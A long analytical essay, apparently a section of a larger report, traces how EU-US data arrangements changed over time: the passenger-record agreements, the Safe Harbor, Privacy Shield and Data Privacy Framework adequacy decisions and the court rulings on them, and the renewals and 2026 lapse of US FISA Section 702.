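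In the talks that followed, the United States obtained much of what it wanted. In its letter, it cited a 2004 law on sharing terrorism information and interpreted the undertakings as no obstacle to sharing with other counter-terrorism agencies. Officials could also collect records more than 72 hours before departure if this was likely to help against a threat to a flight or route, even without a particular suspect. Most members who spoke in the European Parliament's debate deplored the result. The UK Parliament's *Select Committee on European Union Twenty-First Report* names Michael Cashman as the only exception.

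The 2007 agreement weakened safeguards further. As the European Parliament (2007) complained, its safeguards rested on assurances that the US Department of Homeland Security could change unilaterally, and data protection supervisors were no longer included in the joint reviews.

This history fits an explanation based on changing bargaining power better than one in which the baseline slips unnoticed. The retention period rose in one large step, and the Parliament objected loudly at the time but had no vote. After the Lisbon Treaty gave it a veto in December 2009, the next text improved on several points, much as the bargaining models would predict when a party gains the power to refuse.

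### What the Parliament had demanded and what it approved

The Council asked the Parliament for consent to the 2007 agreement in February 2010. According to EDRi's *PNR agreements with US and Australia on the European Parliament's Agenda* (2010), In 't Veld objected to having to choose between yes and no, and thought a yes would be illogical after the Parliament had gone to court. In May, the Parliament postponed the vote and asked for a new agreement.

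*Motion for a resolution on the launch of negotiations* (In 't Veld, Sippel and colleagues, 2010), written on behalf of six political groups, also set out what it called minimum requirements. Airlines could provide data only by the push method, and the data could "in no circumstances" be used for profiling or data mining. Any country receiving the data from the United States would first need a specific finding that it met EU standards. In 't Veld later drew ten "conditions for consent" from this resolution and another that November, both of which had passed almost unanimously.

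Judged by those conditions, the agreement that members approved in April 2012 fell short:

- **Push only.** Every airline had to be able to push data within two years, but the department could still demand access by other means when an airline had technical problems or a serious threat arose. The exception mattered because airlines had reported up to thousands of ad hoc pull requests a month under the previous agreement.
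- **No profiling.** The department could use the records to select travellers for closer questioning. It could not, however, take decisions that seriously harmed someone's legal interests on the basis of automated processing alone.
- **Limited purposes.** A court could order any use of the data. The Commission's legal service had warned in May 2011 that this was no meaningful limit.
- **Transfers to third countries.** The department itself would judge whether a recipient's intended use was acceptable, without a finding by the EU.

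The agreement did better on other conditions. Its safeguards were now in a treaty, and the United States had to share relevant analysis with European police, which in 't Veld welcomed. She still recommended that the Parliament refuse consent. Her committee recommended consent instead, and after the full Parliament gave it, she withdrew her name from the report. In *Blow for EU citizens' civil liberties*, the Greens/EFA group accused the majority of reversing the Parliament's long-standing role. The record supports the group on the push method and profiling, where the Parliament consented to terms below its own published minimum.

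The European Parliament had similarly changed its position on sharing bank data. In February 2010 it rejected an interim agreement that gave US investigators access to payment messages from SWIFT, a company that links banks. In May it insisted that a new deal avoid bulk transfers until the EU could process the data itself, EUbusiness reported. Two months later it approved a revised agreement that still allowed bulk transfers.

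Supporters of the 2012 passenger agreement argued in part that it improved on the 2007 text, and it did. Active storage fell from seven years to five, masking of personal details began after six months, and the Department of Homeland Security had to log all access. The agreement's promise of judicial redress was weaker than it appeared, because another article ruled out any new rights under US law.

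The other reply was that refusal would leave passengers worse off, which was doubtful in the short run. If the Parliament refused, the 2007 agreement would stay provisionally in force while the Commission renegotiated, according to EDRi's *First vote in the EP on PNR Agreement with the USA* (2012). But that agreement was due to expire in July 2014, and either side could end it with 30 days' notice. Transfers could then continue without an EU-wide agreement, as they had with Canada. When the EU's legal basis for transfers there lapsed in September 2009, airlines kept sending the data under separate undertakings that Canada gave to the member states. Even in 2007, the Parliament had acknowledged the benefit of one agreement over 27 bilateral ones.

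The United States also had reasons to avoid a breakdown in talks. In October 2011 the department told Congress that it needed an agreement to protect airlines from lawsuits. Delay had also worked before, when a draft in May 2011 failed to meet the Parliament's criteria and negotiators resumed talks. A second refusal might therefore have won more concessions, though the threat to visa-free travel made it risky.

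### Renewal without a vote

The 2007 agreement would have expired unless the parties replaced it, but the 2012 agreement renews automatically every seven years unless one side gives written notice at least twelve months before a term ends. It entered into force in July 2012, so its first two terms ended in mid-2019 and mid-2026. The EU's legal database still listed it as in force in August 2026, and there is no public sign that either side gave notice before either date. If neither did, the current term runs until 2033.

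The agreement renewed automatically both times because neither party objected. Nobody had to defend the 15-year limit on keeping the data or ask the Parliament for consent again, although the parties had agreed in 2012 to consider whether they needed the ten-year dormant period. Automatic renewal protects the existing safeguards from a hurried renegotiation, but it also leaves their weaknesses in place.

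One provision could even give the two sides a reason to weaken the agreement's safeguards. If the EU sets up its own passenger-data system, they must examine whether that system's standards are less strict than the agreement's and whether they should amend the agreement as a result.

### The Canadian agreement and Opinion 1/15

In 2014 the Parliament asked the Court of Justice to review a new draft agreement with Canada, a step it had voted against for the US agreement two years earlier. The Court replied in Opinion 1/15, of 26 July 2017, that the EU could not conclude the agreement in its draft form.

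This time the judges did examine privacy, and they objected to the transfer of sensitive data. They accepted that Canada could keep passengers' records while they were in the country, but it could keep a passenger's records after departure only if objective evidence showed that the passenger posed a risk. They also required a court or independent body to approve in advance most uses of the data during a passenger's stay.

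Canada and the EU took eight years to agree on a replacement, according to Statewatch's *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws*. The European Parliament approved it by 521 votes to 90, with 45 abstentions. That is 79% in favour, compared with 61% for the US agreement in 2012. The new text prohibits the processing of sensitive data, which directly addresses one of the Court's objections. It also sets retention periods and lets passengers see and correct their data, but the 2012 US agreement does both, so those features alone do not make the Canadian agreement stronger.

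The Canadian case shows how much an external standard can affect a negotiation. Once the Court had rejected the 2014 draft, negotiators could not use it as their baseline, however it compared with earlier texts. The US agreement might well fail the same test, because it lets officials use sensitive data in exceptional cases and keep all passengers' records for up to 15 years, two features the Court objected to in the Canadian draft.

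No court has applied that test to the US agreement. The Court gives this kind of opinion only on agreements that the EU has not yet concluded, so the Parliament could no longer request one after it consented in 2012. A challenge would now have to come another way, for instance through a national court. The EU could instead have given notice before the first renewal, by a deadline in mid-2018, about a year after the opinion. Statewatch recounts that around that time, national data protection authorities told the Commission that the opinion had changed nothing in practice. The text of the US agreement has stayed the same since.

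### The 2012 agreement against the earlier texts

| Term | Compared with 2007 | Compared with 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of unopened records | Stronger: same 15-year total, but earlier masking | Weaker: 15 years, up from 3.5 |
| Storage of opened records | Stronger, for the same reason | Mixed: 15 years, up from 11.5, but with masking |
| Sensitive data | Mixed: a manager must approve its use, but the department no longer has to notify the Commission | Weaker: the 2004 undertakings ruled out its use |
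| Purposes | Mixed: more precise definitions of crimes, but explicit permission for border questioning | Mixed, for the same reason |
| Transfer | Mixed: a push deadline for every airline, but data sent a day earlier | Mixed, for the same reason |
| Redress | Stronger: a treaty commitment replaces a policy decision | Stronger, though without new rights under US law |

The majority in 2012 called the agreement an improvement on its predecessor, while In 't Veld called it a deterioration on many points since 2004, and both descriptions were fair. Data retention is the clearest case of drift, because the one improvement since 2007 left the 15-year total unchanged, and the agreement has now renewed automatically twice with that total in place.

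## Commercial data transfers: Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework

No court has tested the US passenger agreement, but the Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements that let companies send commercial data to the United States. That data includes social media posts, payroll records and much of what European businesses store with American cloud providers. After each ruling, the EU and the United States had to write a new arrangement that addressed the judges' objections, instead of starting from the last text.

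### The test of essential equivalence

The EU restriction that had caused problems for airlines applies to companies in general. The European Commission can lift it for a country by issuing an adequacy decision, a formal finding that the country protects data well enough. Companies may then send data there without further permission. The decisions on the United States cover only American companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles. Each "deal" is therefore a Commission decision that relies on American promises, and the European Parliament cannot veto it.

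The 1995 directive did not define "adequate" protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union did so in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, requiring protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. It later applied the same test to the draft passenger agreement with Canada. A foreign country need not copy EU law, as long as its own methods achieve that level in practice. The Commission must also check periodically whether its finding of adequacy still holds. Because the court based the test on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, it is an external standard for both the Commission and the US government.

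An adequacy decision is hard to remove, however. In *Case C-311/18* (2020), or Schrems II, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that national data protection authorities may not block transfers merely because they disagree with the Commission's finding. They can investigate a complaint and take it to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. The decision binds every member state until the Court of Justice declares it invalid.

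### Three arrangements

| Term | Safe Harbor (2000) | Privacy Shield (2016) | Data Privacy Framework (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on surveillance | None: national security overrode the principles | A presidential directive and written assurances from US officials | An executive order that requires proportionate collection and lists the permitted aims of bulk collection |
| Redress against surveillance | None | An Ombudsperson in the State Department | A Data Protection Review Court that can issue binding decisions |
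| Enforcement against companies | Mainly the Federal Trade Commission | Mainly the Federal Trade Commission | Mainly the Federal Trade Commission |
| Result in court | Struck down in October 2015 | Struck down in July 2020 | Upheld in September 2025, appeal pending |

Under Safe Harbor, an American company certified to the US Department of Commerce that it would follow the framework's privacy principles. If it broke that promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, could pursue it for deceiving the public. But the company could set the principles aside "to the extent necessary to meet national security, public interest, or law enforcement requirements". The European Commission's decision approving Safe Harbor identified no US rules that limited what US agencies could do with the data.

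In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how extensively US intelligence agencies were collecting data from internet companies. That November the Commission reported that every company in PRISM, one of the programmes he had exposed, appeared to be Safe Harbor certified. It wrote that the current implementation of the scheme "cannot be maintained". But it also wrote that revoking the decision would harm the 3,246 companies that by then relied on it, so it opened talks with the US government instead and left the scheme in force for almost two more years.

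In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, asked the Irish data protection commissioner to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States. The commissioner refused, citing the Commission's decision, and Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. On 6 October 2015 the court declared Safe Harbor invalid because the Commission had never found that US law limited surveillance or gave people legal protection against it. The judges added that general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and that a law without any remedy violates the essence of the right to judicial protection. They saw no need to then examine the privacy principles themselves.

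Privacy Shield took effect on 1 August 2016, according to *Reality and Illusion in EU Data Transfer Regulation Post Schrems*. For this agreement, the Commission did analyse US surveillance law at length. It relied heavily on Presidential Policy Directive 28, which limited the use of data about foreigners. President Obama had issued that directive in January 2014, well before the Court's first ruling, so the ruling cannot have prompted it, and Snowden's disclosures are the more likely cause.

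The Court of Justice rejected the Commission's analysis in July 2020. Under Section 702, the surveillance law at issue, a US court approved whole programmes once a year and did not check whether the agencies had properly chosen each target. The US government conceded that the directive gave people no rights they could enforce in court, and the directive allowed bulk collection. A separate executive order let agencies gather data on its way to the United States without judicial review. The national security exception had the same effect as in the 2000 Safe Harbor decision.

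### From no redress to a review court

The Commission reported in 2013 that neither Europeans nor Americans had any administrative or judicial way to see, correct or erase data collected under the surveillance programmes. Privacy Shield offered Europeans an Ombudsperson, a State Department official who could look into their complaints. The Irish High Court doubted that the Ombudsperson counted as a tribunal. The Court of Justice agreed that the post fell short, because the Ombudsperson belonged to the executive, had no special protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders.

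The legal scholars Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* why the obvious next step, letting Europeans sue in the ordinary US courts, would not have worked. Federal courts hear only claimants who can show a concrete injury, and many people who suspect secret surveillance could not do so. Congress could have created a special tribunal, but opponents would almost certainly have challenged the status of its judges under the US constitution. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the privacy group that Schrems chairs, offers the simpler explanation that the United States could not get a law passed.

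President Biden instead signed Executive Order 14086 in October 2022, and his attorney general issued a regulation setting up the Data Protection Review Court. Its judges come from outside the executive, serve fixed terms and cannot hold any other government office. They can examine classified material, and their decisions bind the agencies. The attorney general may not supervise their daily work and may remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

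These rules depend on a principle of US law that the executive must obey its own regulations while they remain in force. The Supreme Court applied it in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which concerned the Watergate prosecutor. Christakis and colleagues acknowledge that the executive can still change the rules, but argue that it would have to repeal the regulation through a public procedure and give reasons. noyb counters that a president can change the underlying order at any moment. Both points matter because the regulation is harder to undo than the order on which the scheme depends.

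On paper, the review court is a large improvement on the Ombudsperson, but it is harder to judge whether it works. *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026) reports that people had filed only two complaints with the court by May 2026. The low number might mean that few people feel wronged, but it is weak evidence that the agencies follow the rules, because people rarely learn that an intelligence agency has their data.

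### Is the third arrangement a copy?

noyb calls the 2023 framework "largely a copy" of the two that the Court annulled. The General Court, the EU's lower court, disagreed on 3 September 2025, when it dismissed a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. It found the review court sufficiently independent and held that US law put sufficient limits on bulk collection, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

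noyb has a point about the structure. Companies still certify themselves, the FTC still polices them, and the surveillance limits still come from the president and not from Congress. The description is wrong about redress, though. The Ombudsperson lacked binding powers and protection against dismissal, and the review court has both for as long as the order and the regulation stand. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an executive promise can be essentially equivalent to a law.

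The General Court may also have applied the test less strictly than the Court of Justice would. Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*, notes that it relied mainly on a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, which allows states some latitude on intelligence, and set aside stricter rulings by the Court of Justice. She also sees a weaker standard in its use of "substantial" instead of "essential" equivalence. A reader's comment on her article convincingly rebuts that point by noting that the French versions of the earlier judgments used the same word.

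Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 on four grounds, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025). He argues first that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent, and second that a body created by executive act is not a tribunal "previously established by law", as the Charter requires. Third, he argues that an independent authority should have to approve bulk collection in advance. The fourth ground concerns the president's power to secretly add to the permitted aims of bulk collection. He has dropped his earlier complaints about data security and automated decisions.

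The first and third grounds are closely connected. In 2020 the Court of Justice criticised bulk collection that escaped "any judicial review". The General Court read this to mean that review after the event is enough, and it relied on the Data Protection Review Court to provide that review. If the Court of Justice finds that this body is not independent, the General Court's reasoning on bulk collection could fail as well. Latombe was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026.

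### Weaker safeguards under an unchanged text

The Commission has not rewritten its 2023 decision, but two of the US bodies it relied on have changed. In January 2025 the White House removed three of the five members, all Democrats, of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an agency that checks how US counter-terrorism programmes affect privacy. Satish, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, reports that their removal left the board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review of the complaints system. The attorney general is also supposed to consult the board before appointing judges to the review court.

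The General Court cited the board's independence in support of its ruling, even though the board had by then lacked a quorum for months. It could do so because it considered only the situation in July 2023, when the Commission adopted the decision, as EU courts normally do in a direct challenge like Latombe's. Schrems's first case reached the Court of Justice through a complaint to a national authority, and the judges held that they must take later events into account. A new complaint of that kind could therefore raise later events that Latombe's appeal probably cannot.

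The second change concerns the FTC. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent. The European Commission's 2023 decision had described the FTC as independent because a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that restriction no longer applies.

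On 31 July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, asked the Commission to assess the effect of the ruling. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the Board's chair, Talus (2026), called independent supervision one of the key elements of an adequacy finding. noyb went further and urged the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision.

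Officials from both sides replied at a conference in November, Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical impact because the FTC can still enforce companies' promises. He added that few disputes reach the FTC. If an American shop misuses a Belgian customer's address, for example, the customer complains first to the shop, then to an independent complaints body, and can then go to binding arbitration. The FTC becomes involved only if all this fails.

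That reply shows that the FTC has kept its powers, but it does not address the agency's independence. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will might discourage them from pursuing a favoured company without any change in the law. The law firm analysis in Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* likewise predicts that the FTC's enforcement priorities will follow the president's more closely.

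Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission called the matter an "ongoing assessment" and said that the ruling chiefly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. This is accurate, and both Schrems rulings concerned government access, but EU law also requires independent supervision of private companies. Max Noll's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) cites a 2010 judgment in which the Court of Justice required independence even for authorities that oversee only the private sector, and concludes that the FTC no longer meets this standard.

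Noll suggests that the president could restore the FTC's independence by executive order, at least for European data, as Biden did for the review court. Noll thinks this is unlikely. The removed PCLOB members say their dismissal violated the order meant to restrain the president, and their case was still in the courts in August 2026.

Christakis and colleagues argue that the *Slaughter* ruling does not also undermine the review court, because the Supreme Court restricted what Congress may impose on a president, whereas the executive imposed the review court's rules on itself. The justices also left open whether Congress may protect judges in specialised tribunals from removal, and they did not disturb the protection of lower-ranking officials. The three scholars are defending a design they had proposed, but their reading of the ruling is persuasive. Under that reading, the executive can still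 change the rules it has made.

The adequacy decision remained in force on 1 December 2026, according to Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026). Schrems told reporters in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, which will rely partly on the FTC ruling.

### What the Court's standard achieved

Without the Court, the Commission would probably have negotiated some improvements to Safe Harbor, since it had already started talks. The United States would have been much less likely to create a tribunal with power over its own intelligence agencies. Christakis and colleagues describe starting in 2022 from the defects the judges had identified and looking for ways to fix them under US law. The judgment was thus the baseline for the third arrangement, and a text only slightly better than Privacy Shield would have risked a third defeat in court.

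But the Court acts slowly, and only when someone brings a case. Safe Harbor operated for more than 15 years before the Court invalidated it, and Privacy Shield for almost four. Together, the two decisions authorised transfers for just over 19 of the 20 years between July 2000 and July 2020, and the rulings could not retrieve data already sent to the United States.

They also did not stop the transfers, because companies could use standard contractual clauses, which are terms written by the Commission that commit the recipient to protecting the data. In 2020 the Court upheld these clauses but required companies to suspend transfers if foreign law made it impossible for the recipient to comply. According to Christakis and colleagues, most transfers to the United States already use such clauses, and the limits in Biden's order protect that data too. Losing the adequacy decision would mean more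 paperwork and legal risk for over 3,700 participating companies, but it would not halt transfers altogether.

This default helps explain why negotiators could take almost three years to replace Privacy Shield. It also weakens the argument that the EU must accept any available deal to keep data moving. But the legal risk may be growing. Satish notes that in January 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission itself to pay damages for unlawfully transferring a person's data. This was the first such award, and she expects it could encourage mass claims.

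The improvements also closely followed the judges' objections. The provisions on surveillance and redress changed after the Court found fault with them. The FTC's role, which neither ruling had condemned, stayed much the same and is now in doubt.

The 2023 text sets tighter limits on surveillance than Privacy Shield did and provides much stronger redress. Safe Harbor had neither. Supervision of companies, however, has weakened. The FTC has the same role as in 2000 and 2016, but its commissioners, who were legally protected against dismissal at will in both those years, lost that protection in June 2026.

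## Section 702: renewals of a US surveillance law

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the surveillance law that the EU's Court of Justice criticised in 2020. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date, renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and let it lapse in June 2026. Privacy-minded members of both parties have long wanted officials to get a warrant before they search the collected data for an American's messages, but Congress has never adopted that rule.

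### How agencies collect and search messages

Ordinary FISA surveillance requires an individual court order. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, the court approves whole programmes instead. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want and set rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. If the court approves, analysts choose the targets themselves. Each target must be a foreigner they reasonably believe is abroad. The analysts specify a phone number or email address the target uses, and American phone and internet companies must hand over the communications.

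The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimates that there were 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. Surveillance under individual FISA orders had only 606 targets.

Agencies may not target Americans, a term that here includes permanent residents. But if a target in Karachi emails a cousin in Chicago, the cousin's messages to the target enter the database too. Officials call this incidental collection. A *query* is a search of the stored data, such as a search for the cousin's name or email address. An analyst can run a query without a judge's approval if it is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The warrant proposal would apply to these searches and leave the original collection unchanged. It would protect only Americans, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702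 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out, so officials could still search for a foreign user's messages without a warrant.

### The 2008 law and its three renewals

| Text | Safeguards added | Powers widened | Warrant for queries about Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yearly court review, ban on targeting Americans | Surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual orders | Not included |
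| 2012 | None | None | A Senate committee considered limits on queries but added none |
| 2018 | Court-reviewed rules for queries, a record of each search term about an American, a court order before the FBI could read some results | A route for the NSA to resume "about" collection | House rejected it, 183 to 233 |
| 2024 | Approval and written reasons for FBI queries, an audit of each one, a ban on most searches for evidence of crime alone | More companies must assist, drug trafficking counts as foreign intelligence | House tied, 212 to 212 |

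The 2012 renewal changed only the law's expiry date, and Congress left in place a safeguard that had been weakened the year before. The first court-approved rules barred the National Security Agency (NSA) from using Americans' names or identifiers to search the content it collected. In October 2011 the surveillance court let the government remove that bar. Because the bar was in the rules rather than the statute, comparing the 2008 and 2012 statutes would not reveal the change.

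"About" collection means gathering messages that merely mention a target's address or number. The NSA stopped this in 2017. The 2018 law let the agency resume it after notifying Congress, and the 2024 law withdrew that permission.

Supporters usually count 56 changes in the 2024 law. FBI searches now exclude Section 702 data unless the employee chooses to include it. For a query about an American, employees must write down their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit the query within 180 days. The law also expanded the group that must assist with surveillance to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. When the government asked to collect intelligence on drug trafficking under the law's new definition of foreign intelligence, the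 court refused in February 2025 because the NSA's and CIA's privacy rules did not protect Americans strictly enough. It approved an amended version in April.

The tied vote shows how much the starting text can matter. The bill before the House had no warrant rule, and a tie defeats an amendment there, so supporters of a warrant rule fell one vote short. In December 2023 the House Judiciary Committee had approved a different bill, with a warrant rule, by 35 to 2. If House leaders had started from that bill, the same tie would have kept the rule in, because opponents would have needed a majority to remove it. Some members might have voted differently, though, and the Senate would still have had to agree.

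### What the query counts show

| Year | FBI queries about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Nearly 3 million |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The counts from 2022 onward appear in a government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The 2021 figure comes from a speech by Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, in the House debate of April 29, 2026, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, according to The Record.

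About 98% of the fall in FBI queries since 2021 came before Congress passed the 2024 law, which Jordan credited with the improvement. ODNI acknowledges that the law partly wrote into statute what the FBI was already doing. 2021 was also an unusual year, because the FBI ran a large share of its queries in one hunt for potential victims of foreign hackers. The law may deserve more credit for the further 90% drop between 2023 and 2024, and it makes the FBI's own reforms harder to undo. Queries rose by about a third in 2025, which ODNI described as a slight increase.

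The number of searches that break the rules matters more than the total. Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that a surveillance court opinion from April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on protesters and on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Jordan told the House that in the year after the 2024 law, only 127 of 9,089 searches (1.4%) broke the rules, mostly through typing and clerical errors.

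Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted the recent figures because the FBI reports them itself. He said the Trump administration had removed internal watchdogs, reassigned compliance staff and dismissed most members of the privacy oversight board. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that career staff, an inspector general and the surveillance court also check the FBI's work. He said he had seen no evidence that the administration was misusing Section 702.

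The official totals may also leave out some searches. According to Banner and Backbone, citing WIRED, the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records. The ruling is still secret. If analysts did not log those searches as queries, the totals are too low. The drop through 2024 is easier to trust than the 2025 figure because it happened while the watchdogs were still in their posts. Raskin himself said the Biden administration had largely carried out the reforms.

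### From deadline to lapse in 2026

The 2024 renewal was due to expire on April 20, 2026. President Trump asked for an 18-month extension without changes. That proposal and a five-year extension failed because of Republican defections, and on April 17 Congress passed a 10-day extension, as Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported.

On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. Forty-two Democrats supported it and 22 Republicans opposed it, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The bill would have strengthened the 2024 rules:

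- Only a lawyer, and no longer a supervisor, could approve an FBI query about an American.
- A civil liberties official at ODNI would review the FBI's written reasons every month.
- FBI employees who deliberately broke the query rules could go to prison for up to five years.

The bill did not require a warrant for queries. One section covered warrants for targeting Americans, but Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, objected that it only restated existing law. Himes had proposed that a judge approve FBI access to the results of a query about an American, and he voted for the bill even though House leaders did not allow a vote on his proposal.

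To win over Republican holdouts, Speaker Mike Johnson had added an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader had repeatedly said his chamber would not accept. The next day the Senate sent back a short extension instead. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reported that the House approved it by 261 votes to 111. The extension, U.S. Congress' *S. 4465* (2026), changed only the expiry date, from April 30 to June 12. That is 43 days, though news reports called it a 45-day extension.

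Before the Senate acted, Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long campaigned for a warrant rule, read a letter into the record. In it, the two leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish the surveillance court's March ruling within 15 days. The administration did not, and it also missed a legal deadline in September. Members therefore kept negotiating over the query rules while the public could not read the court's latest findings on how agencies had followed them.

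By early June the parties seemed to be moving toward a three-year renewal with moderate changes and no warrant rule. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while he was the president's choice, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). On June 5 the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. On June 11 the House rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day. Nineteen Republicans opposed that extension because it lacked a warrant rule, Locke Step writes, but most of the opposition came from Democrats objecting to Pulte. The lapse thus resulted mainly from a dispute over who would run the system.

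Himes, who is in line to chair the Intelligence Committee, warned that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections gave supporters of the law a new reason to hurry. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, had proposed attaching a renewal to the annual defence bill. The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA asked Congress to act by December 9. But the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee opposed using the defence bill, and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, thought a renewal this year was unrealistic.

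Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December negotiators were close to releasing the defence bill's final text. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that party leaders were also considering merging the bill with a government funding bill, which would make it even harder to vote against. Congress had not renewed Section 702 by December 4.

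### Why the lapse did not stop collection

The surveillance court approved a new certification in March 2026, about a month before the law was first due to expire. Transition rules from 2008 keep the certification in force for its full year. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that comply with instructions under it keep their protection from lawsuits, and the court can compel those that refuse. A refusal could cost a company $250,000 a day.

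Some supporters feared that companies would stop cooperating while they challenged the orders. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told NPR that the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that Congress should not have accepted any avoidable risk. Later evidence suggests that little changed. In November Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

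The certification also weakened the deadline as a bargaining tool. In their warning about sunset clauses, Romer and Rosenthal assumed that refusing a renewal would end the programme. In June, members of Congress could refuse to renew the law and still expect surveillance to continue for about nine more months.

That changes when the certification expires on March 17, 2027. Without a new law, the agencies would probably have to drop most of their 350,000 targets, because they could hardly seek individual orders for all of them. Such orders covered 606 people and groups in 2025. Supporters argue that Congress must act well before March to leave time for new court orders. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, replies that applying for new certifications extends the old ones until the court rules. This would presumably help only if Congress had revived the law by then.

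It is also uncertain what will happen after March if Congress does not act. In June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. If the president could lawfully continue some of the surveillance under such an order, critics who let the law expire might get fewer safeguards than Congress had offered them.

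### Do deadlines block the warrant rule?

Critics say deadlines let supporters renew the law without a vote on its most contested feature. According to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), 27 groups asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. If the renewal were included, a member who wanted a warrant rule could support that rule only by voting against the whole bill. Congress used the defence bill for a short extension in December 2023, and the House allowed no amendments to the three-year renewal in April 2026.

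But the 2024 deadline led to a vote on the warrant requirement, which failed by the narrowest possible margin. Congress also added the new safeguards of 2018 and 2024 in laws it had to pass to keep the programme. A permanent law would have given critics fewer chances to demand changes. Their complaint applies better to the leaders who decide which text and amendments members can vote on. A deadline gives those leaders more power because it leaves little time to write another bill.

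Supporters answer that the 2024 changes have worked and that a warrant rule would endanger security. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, told the House that 63% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information. That is a good reason to continue the collection, but it is a weak argument against a warrant rule, which would leave the collection in place.

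Their better argument is against requiring a warrant for the searches themselves. Stewart Baker, another former NSA general counsel, told Congress that officials should not need a separate warrant for information they had already collected lawfully. The FBI also searches the data for Americans who may be victims of a foreign plot, and it could seldom show probable cause against a victim. A warrant rule could make exceptions for such cases and for emergencies, but officials would still lose time deciding whether an exception applied.

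Courts have not settled the constitutional question. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that a query needs its own review under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. A judge in Brooklyn later ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, but she let prosecutors keep the evidence. The Constitution could serve as an external standard, but Congress has not yet had to rewrite the law to meet it.

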